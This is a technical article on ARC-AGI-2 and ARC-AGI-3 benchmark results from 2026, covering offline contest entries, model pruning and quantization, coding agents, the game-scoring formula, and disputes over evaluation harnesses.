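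Memorized answers don't explain the 90% either. At maximum effort, Opus 5 solved 95% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and scored 90.4% on the semi-private ones, which are equally hard for people. With 120 tasks in each set, the gap could easily be due to chance. The semi-private tasks could have leaked, but the private contest tasks have never left the contest's own system. In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that an entry running offline had scored 91.25% on those private tasks.

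None of this rules out the new kind of overfitting, which would raise scores on public and hidden tasks alike. ARC-AGI-2 had been public for 16 months when Opus 5 was tested on it, and anyone could use its 1,000 training tasks to generate more. The high scores therefore fit ARC Prize's claim about knowledge quite well. In the same January 2026 report, ARC Prize predicted that engineering would be enough to close the gap in accuracy on these puzzles, but that closing the gap in efficiency would need new scientific ideas. The contest result fits the prediction about efficiency less well, because the winning entry had to run on a modest computer.

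ARC-AGI-3's games are a harder test of the claim, since practice on grid puzzles doesn't teach a model to explore a game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on hidden games under the standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalization, a clear change of tone from its January report. The format was about six months old by then, and sample games were public, so the model's training may have included similar games too.

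The 2026 results therefore weaken mainly the strong form of the claim, that reasoning can't get far beyond what a model has practised. A weaker form, that models do much better once training has covered a type of problem, still fits every score on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It is also hard to refute, because people can always explain a success by saying that the training must have covered that type of problem. A fairer test would record how models do on a new format on the day it appears, before any company can train on it.

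## Coding agents that passed 85% on contest hardware

Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5 run in data centres, but an entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest must answer the 240 hidden tasks offline, in twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards. Under these limits, the best entry of 2025 scored 24.03% on the private set, according to ARC Prize. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

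Chen's score is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, and the 2025 winner's to solving about 29. The standings showed only scores on the semi-private tasks, so trial and error on the private tasks can't explain the jump, even with 98,208 entries across the 2026 contests for ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

ARC Prize had set 85% as the contest's target. It had also promised the Grand Prize to the top entry whatever its score, because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 track. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the Grand Prize. The winning systems are open source.

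### A budget of 62,000 tokens per test input

The budget of about 62,000 tokens per test input follows from the speed that Nguyen and Trinh measured on the contest computer with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights:

```
490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds   ≈  21 million tokens
21 million tokens ÷ about 340 test inputs ≈  62,000 tokens per input
```

Hard puzzles often need more than that. On the public tasks, Nguyen and Trinh let the model reason for up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and 168 of 344 attempts reached the limit. The system then made the model answer immediately, and only 8% of these answers were right. Attempts that finished on their own were right between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on their length. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since harder puzzles take longer.

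Raising the token limit didn't help on the contest computer. With two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens per test input, the model scored 26.81% on the semi-private tasks. With up to 88,000 tokens, it scored 18.89% because time ran out with many inputs still unanswered.

Nguyen and Trinh did better by limiting the tokens each attempt could use. Their best schedule started a first attempt on every input, with a limit of 56,000 tokens, before starting any second attempts, which were limited to 32,000. As the deadline approached, it lowered these limits so that each attempt could still finish. With this schedule and several other changes, a fine-tuned version of the model scored 44.03%. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model with no time limit, so these changes together roughly made up for the limit.

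Checking a program can also waste time. In one run, the system requested a Python program separately after each answer, so the model had to reprocess about 55,000 tokens each time. This took about 1.8 of the twelve hours, and the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. When a later version wrote the grid and the program in a single request, the programs made up only 4.5% of the generated tokens. Between 73% and 78% of the programs that reproduced every demonstration pair were also right on the test input.

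### Fitting a large model into little memory

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder also used. It is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains 512 small networks called experts, and a router picks ten of them for each token. The model has 125 billion weights plus another 51 billion in a lookup table, but it uses only about 6 billion for any one token.

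This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. Nguyen and Trinh count 120.8 billion weights in the main layers' experts. At the usual 16 bits each, these would take up about 242 gigabytes, but the four cards have 96 in total. Nguyen and Trinh stored each weight in 4 bits, which reduces the total to about 60 gigabytes. Frieder used 3 bits, which reduces it to about 45.

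The cards also need room for the *key-value cache*, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text it has processed. With all the experts loaded, Nguyen and Trinh's cache held 547,542 tokens. One attempt of 96,000 tokens took up almost a fifth of it, so the cards could work on only a few puzzles at a time. In a simulation of the full run with attempts of that length, about 160 of 343 test inputs got no answer.

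Both teams therefore removed some of the experts, which is called *pruning*. One way to choose them is to score each expert j by how much it contributes when the router picks it:

```
S_j = average over the tokens sent to expert j of:   g_j × ‖f_j‖
```

Here g_j is the weight the router gives the expert for that token, and ‖f_j‖ is the size of the expert's output. Nguyen and Trinh compared published lists based on this score with a list of the experts the model used most often on ARC training tasks. Each version made 246 attempts at public tasks.

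| Experts kept per layer | How they were chosen | Correct attempts (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | All | 78 |
| 384 | Contribution | 87 |
| 288 | Contribution | 66 |
| 288 | Frequency of use on ARC | 58 |
| 288 | Contribution, with the least-used experts exchanged | 80 |

Removing a quarter of the experts enlarged the cache two and a half times and raised the speed from 342 to 521 tokens per second, with no measurable harm. Deeper cuts worked only with a careful choice of experts, and even the best list of 288 damaged the model's ability to write code that compiles, which this test didn't measure. On the contest computer, 91 of the pruned model's 248 programs didn't compile. Nguyen and Trinh then restored eight experts per layer, chosen mainly for their use in writing code. In a matched comparison, this cut the share of programs that didn't compile from 38% to 5%. That improvement is probably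 more important than a few correct grids, because the system depends on writing programs.

### Frieder's agents

Frieder scored 87.22% on the contest leaderboard with *coding agents*. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. In the earlier loops by Greenblatt and Berman, fixed software determined most of the steps. Frieder's agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but they use the open Qwen model instead of OpenAI's own.

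Each agent works independently in its own workspace, where it writes and tests programs for a task's rule. A *refiner* then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate output grids. It can catch mistakes that the demonstration pairs don't reveal. For example, a refiner that examined the test output of the faulty border program could notice that the stray green cells don't touch the object they are supposed to surround.

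Three bits can represent only eight values, so the compression rounds every weight heavily. To make the compressed model accurate enough for this work, Frieder used *quantization-aware distillation*, which trains a compressed model to imitate a more precise one while accounting for the rounding.

Agents also switch constantly between writing and running code, which could waste time as Nguyen and Trinh's second requests did. Frieder changed the serving software to keep an agent's session while a program runs, so the model has less text to reprocess afterwards. The software also moves part of the model's record of earlier text from the graphics cards to the computer's ordinary memory. To speed up writing, a small drafting model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Frieder trained the drafting model on records of the agents' work so that its predictions suit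 the text the agents write.

The same records supplied material for reinforcement learning. It was *offline*, meaning that the model learned from stored attempts and didn't have to make new ones at every step. The recorder saved the exact tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. It also saved the probability the model had given each token. Training changes those probabilities, so the old attempts gradually stop being typical of the current model. A common correction weights each recorded token by a ratio:

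```
weight = probability under the current model / probability when recorded
```

If a token's probability was 0.2 when the agent wrote it and is now 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much. Frieder loaded the retrained weights in one of the selected ARC-AGI-2 submissions, though it may not be the one that scored 87.22%.

Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the score came from many complementary choices. This is plausible, but a finished system's total score can't show how much each part contributed or whether all were needed.

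### ARCANA's smaller networks

Kunbo Zhang and colleagues divided the work among four much smaller components in *ARCANA*, a system unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. They trained networks for this job instead of using a large general language model. A six-layer perception network groups the cells into objects and records how the objects relate. A second network proposes programs from a language of 47 grid operations, and a third component runs them on the demonstration pairs. The fourth analyzes the failures and steers the next proposals away from programs like those that failed. A learned controller decides which components to run, to save time on easy tasks.

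ARCANA's score for a program gives some credit for partial success:

```
V = average over pairs of:   exact match + 0.3 × cell accuracy + 0.1 × similarity
```

Exact match is 1 or 0, and similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images are. On the border puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged gets 60%, 69% and 24% of the cells right in the three pairs, so it scores about 0.15 for cell accuracy and at most 0.1 for similarity. A program that solves one pair perfectly scores about 0.47 from that pair alone, while one that narrowly misses all three scores less than 0.4. The formula thus reduces the weakness ironbar pointed out in counting correct cells.

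ARCANA revises its guesses much as Frieder's system does, but it can only combine the operations it was given, whereas a coding agent can write a missing one. Zhang and colleagues report that ARCANA clearly outperformed both direct grid prediction and ordinary program synthesis within the 2026 contest limits, and they call it the best open-source system. The contest winners are also open source, so the best open-source system would now have to score above 91.25%.

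### What produced the jump

The 2025 and 2026 entries ran on the same four GPUs for the same twelve hours, so faster hardware can't explain the rise from 24% to 91%. But these limits don't cover training done beforehand, and the makers of open models use far more computation to train them than a contest entry uses.

The next table compares entries run on the same computer and the same 120 semi-private tasks. The NVARC figures are averages of several runs, and the others are single scores.

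| Entry | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, as released | Grid predictor, 4 billion weights | 28.96% |
| NVARC, with more training and better scheduling | Same | 33.06% |
| Case and Danger | AlexNot and NVARC combined | 31.53% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, early run | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, best run | Same, fine-tuned | 44.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, first run at high effort | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all experts | 25.00% |
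| Nguyen and Trinh, best run | Same, pruned, with a program checker | 56.67% |
| Frieder | Same original model, pruned and retrained | 87.22% |

Passing 85% probably required better open models. Nguyen and Trinh made 136 runs with their own versions of NVARC's grid predictor, and none scored above 35%. Case and Danger combined the predictor with symbolic search and did not score above 35% either. ARC Prize reported that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, which is remarkable for such a small network but far from 85%.

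The new models did better because they reasoned at length. When Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 examples to output the answer grid immediately, it scored 2.08%.

In their first runs at high reasoning effort, though, both Qwen models scored slightly below the released NVARC system. They overtook it only after Nguyen and Trinh changed how the system used memory and time. Fine-tuning explains little of the 27-billion-weight model's improvement. With one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens, the fine-tuned version solved 63 of 172 public test inputs and the original solved 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later version, trained on more data, including other models' reasoning, scored only 29.03% in the configuration that had produced 44.03%.

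Engineering for speed and memory therefore made a large difference, but its exact share of the gain is uncertain. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score rose from 25.00% to 32.64% after the first pruning and to 44.17% after the second, but the second step also fixed a fault that had restarted every attempt lasting more than two hours. Scores also vary between runs, and Nguyen and Trinh estimate that two single runs must differ by about 5.4 points before the difference is meaningful.

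The evidence for the agent design is weaker. Letting the model check its program up to twice during the first attempt, along with two small speed improvements, raised the score from 53.33% to 54.44%, and to 55.28% in a repeat run. In a twelve-hour rehearsal on the public tasks, the version with checks solved 60.47% of the test inputs, compared with 59.88% for the version that answered directly. But this agent could only test a program it had already written, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can freely explore a puzzle in their own workspace. In a small trial that allowed such exploration with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the 27-billion-weight model solved 5 of 20 inputs, compared with 7 and 4 in two runs without tools.

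Nguyen and Trinh's best run and Frieder's started from the same open model, so the choice of model can't explain the 30-point gap between them. Frieder's agents had more freedom, the refiner reviewed their answers, and the model had further training on recorded work. Frieder also used stronger compression and different serving software, which may have left more tokens for each puzzle. Because these changes were made together, the scores don't show how much of the gap came from better agents, better training or greater speed. The changes probably depended on one another, since an agent that tests several ideas needs both enough tokens to do so and a model that can write working programs after compression.

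## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of small video games in which the player has to gather evidence by playing, whereas a grid puzzle provides all the evidence at once in its demonstration pairs. At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI systems.

There are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this format is meant to test: exploring, working out how the game behaves, working out the goal, and planning a way to reach it.

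Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Like the grid puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge. The designers also checked that the games differed, counting two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, which should make practice on the public games less useful.

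### A walk through one game

The public game ls20 has seven levels. The first opens with a blue and orange square on a tiled floor. A small blue shape sits inside a black box, and a white and grey plus sign is elsewhere on the floor. A yellow bar, three red squares and a larger blue shape appear around the edge of the screen.

Suppose the player presses the "up" key. The blue and orange square moves up one tile and the yellow bar gets shorter. This suggests that the square is the player's piece and that the bar counts the remaining moves. The next clue is in the two blue shapes, drawn here at the same size:

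```
Shape at the edge      Shape in the box
# # #                  # # #
# . .                  . . #
# . #                  # . #
```

A quarter turn clockwise makes the first shape match the second. Stepping onto the plus sign changes the shape at the edge. That shape works like a key, and the box works like a lock. The player has to keep stepping onto the plus sign until the two shapes match, then enter the box. The change is easy to miss because it happens far from the piece that caused it.

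Random moves win this level about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize allows this rate on tutorial levels, but on other levels random play should succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of the 13 people who tried ls20 completed all seven levels.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize tested the games on paid members of the public in San Francisco, usually 10 to 15 people per game. Nobody had seen a game before playing it, and a game qualified only if at least two people completed it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number finished.

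The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. With h for the human baseline on a level and a for the agent's number of actions, the formulas are:

```
Level score    S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )        0 if the agent doesn't finish

Game score     E = min( Σ l over completed levels,  Σ l × S_l ) / Σ l over all levels
```

Here l is the number of the level, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The final score is the average over all games. ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason or run code for as long as it likes without losing points. (The technical paper prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

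If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent needs 40, it earns (20/40)² = 25% of the credit. The next table shows the scoring for an invented game in which the agent completes five of the six levels.

| Level | Baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × level number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 1.15 (capped) | 4.60 |
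| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10.35. Dividing by 21, the sum of the level numbers, gives a score of 49%. Even with perfect play on the first five levels, the agent could not have scored more than 15/21, or 71%.

### Objections to the scoring

Critics objected that the score doesn't show how much of a game an agent completes. An agent that finished every level of every game with three times the baseline number of actions would score only 11%. ARC Prize replies that without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, and that a test of learning should penalize blind trial and error. A similar approach won its preview contest in 2025. StochasticGoose used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of them as it could, and scored 12.58%.

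That is a good reason to penalize wasted actions, although it doesn't show that squaring is the right penalty. The share of levels completed would be a useful second figure.

A related rule stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level. ARC Prize says this hardly affects scores, because the agent would earn at most 4% of the level's credit by continuing. But this doesn't account for the later levels, which the agent can no longer play. An agent that needed six times the baseline on the first of six levels and matched the baseline on the rest would score about 95% without the cutoff and zero with it. Such cases may be rare, since the first level is easy.

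The human baseline caused more disagreement. At launch it was the second-best result among ten players, and The Decoder warned that people and machines were not measured on the same scale. As on ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% was a group score. In ARC Prize's records, players completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

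ARC Prize later replaced the second-best result with the median, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. It also raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent performance. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The baseline is still hard to match on late levels because it excludes people who gave up earlier. In the game sp80, for example, only 2 of 12 people reached the end.

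### Scores since March 2026

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard conditions are the same for every model, while the provider's adapter keeps a model's reasoning between moves.

| Date | Model | Standard conditions | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
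| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The December scores come from the results that ARC Prize announced with those of its 2026 contests.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the runs with the adapter or cover only completed levels, because a model that beat the median person on 96% of all levels would have scored far above 62.7%. Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the game and planning moves.

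More reasoning also made Astra cheaper to run. Under the standard conditions, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. With more reasoning per move, it needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. The maximum-effort run still cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers no more than about $20.

### What early models got wrong

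ARC-AGI-3 records every move, so researchers can see how a player failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models playing public games. The models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. The researchers wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

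Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the bucket. It never connected the two, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted moves testing that idea.

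In other cases, a model completed a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept clicking targets to "fill" them and got no further. Completing an early level is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a game.

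Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. This comparison is a little uncertain because GPT-5.5's default runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself.

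### The dispute over harnesses

Some of this confusion may have come from the *harness*, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, sends it the frames as text, and provides no tools. The model can carry notes forward in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every move.

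According to OpenAI, this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a frame takes more than 4,000 characters, so the history could hold only about 40 frames.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and it used *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI made the changes one at a time and found that each helped, but it published only the combined score, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

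GPT-5.6 Sol's new score doesn't show that it had overtaken Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reported that the score beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that on the harder semi-private games. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence for OpenAI's argument because it used hidden games. At high reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning and compacted the history. The adapter also cut the cost from $40,705 to $18,817.

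Custom harnesses go further than this adapter. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. If the program for ls20 left out the plus sign's effect on the key, for example, its predictions would stop matching the screen as soon as the player stepped on the plus sign. The system first ran each game with one model, then reran games that scored below 80 with another and kept the better result, so its score is higher than a single attempt would give.

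*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that submits a prediction with every batch of moves. The agent raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. Another system from NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, which the company compared with a baseline of 30% for the model alone. That baseline matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, which are harder, so part of the gain comes from the difference in games. Three other systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored at least 99% on the public set, at costs from $400 to $2,986, according to their developers.

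ARC Prize argues for a common harness because custom software can contain its developers' understanding of the games. In the extreme case, software that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public set. To test the problem directly, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then ran them on the rest. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on bp35 stayed at 0%. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that its own system's tools may have adapted indirectly to the public games, and calls the private games the decisive test.

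A common harness also makes models easier to compare, since each gets the same prompt and the same kind of memory. ARC Prize compares this to a person who walks into its testing centre with no preparation, although that person remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

OpenAI argues for testing each model with its own settings because it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that customers would rarely meet. The same harness can also handicap one company's models more than another's. In the same Decoder report, Chollet acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons less equal, but he accepted this as long as the settings and cost were clear.

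ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right. Its objection to custom harnesses is convincing, but that objection hardly applies to an adapter that stores reasoning and summaries and contains no strategy for the games. The adapter score is the better measure of what a model can do in normal use. The standard score is useful for comparing models that must rely on written notes, but it can't show which model is best overall. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions, but ARC Prize's December results give no adapter score for it.

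### The offline contest

In the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3, entrants had to supply their own model as well as the harness. Each entry had nine hours to play the hidden games, without internet access, on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry on 30 June, with "The Duck". The system used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, and stored the state of the game as variables in a running Python session. The model repeatedly wrote code, took an action and looked at the result. It could view the game as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a tool that enlarged parts of the screen. When the history grew too long, The Duck dropped the oldest messages.

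ARC Prize reports that specialised tools made The Duck worse, and that The Duck's developers credited their progress to better models and images. The second- and third-placed entries had no Python session. They showed pictures of the game to another open model, Gemma-4-31B, which replied with its next moves. Scores were still very low at this stage, with The Duck at 1.21 out of 100 and the runner-up at 0.87.

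Five months later, Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second.

Frieder's system, which reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, also played the games and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The final ranking uses different games from the leaderboard, so this score doesn't show that the system was better than the winner. Frieder had each agent test its ideas about a game with a few moves at a time. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it could still read after the text that led to them had dropped out of the model's memory. The record of rejected ideas should help with a problem ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5, which kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

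Frieder's system learned about each hidden game only through this text and these files. It didn't retrain the model on the games, and it had no network trained to explore. After six hours, one of the selected entries switched to weights that Frieder had trained beforehand with reinforcement learning.

Alexis Fox and colleagues, who had built the Duke harness, won the contest's paper prize with a related idea. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done, and lets the model search it with code.

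### Perception or planning?

Harsidak Singh Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that agents fail at these games mainly because they misperceive the grid, as earlier models did with the static puzzles. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. When the model got the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. When it got a picture, it won in 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the objects and could run Python, it won in 6.

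These results come from one trial of each form. The last figure also looks too low, since Banwait's own analysis puts the plus sign six steps from the start, and the player must then reach the box. But the difference between failing after 200 actions and winning in about 20 is large, and it agrees with the earlier evidence that text obscures a grid's layout.

In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but won in six actions once it also had a briefing on the objects and rules. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the game. But the briefing also explained what each object did, which a player normally has to discover by experiment. So the test shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had first failed because it misread the grid or because it hadn't worked out how the game behaves.

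Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, used ordinary code to identify objects and calculate facts about them, such as which places the player can reach. It presented these facts as certain, but marked each object's likely role as a guess and supplied a one-move test for it. This caution was sensible, because on 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop the system, Sarbloh correctly identified the player's piece in only 6 of the 14 with keyboard controls.

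On the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without this briefing and 63.5% with it. The difference is small for two single runs, and other settings may have differed too. In the run without the briefing, 72% of the lost points came from levels the agent never completed, and 28% from using too many actions on levels it completed. Banwait attributes the unfinished levels mainly to misperception. In one of the examples, however, the agent declared a game unsolvable after 739 actions, which could just as well be a failure to find the rule or the goal.

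On the hidden contest games, an earlier version of Sarbloh scored 6.06. Adding a lasting memory for goals, plans and findings raised the score to 10.98, and adding the full perception system, along with further changes to memory, raised it to 16.53. Frieder started from the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 75.56 on the leaderboard. Perception clearly matters, but these results don't support the claim that it matters most. Memory, how an agent tests its ideas and the training of the model could all account for much of the difference.

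### The unclaimed prize and ARC-AGI-4

The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 was still unclaimed in December 2026, because the systems that scored close to 100% ran on commercial models and could not enter the offline contest. ARC Prize had said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, noting that the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and are far simpler than the real world.

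ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test is meant to measure what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.
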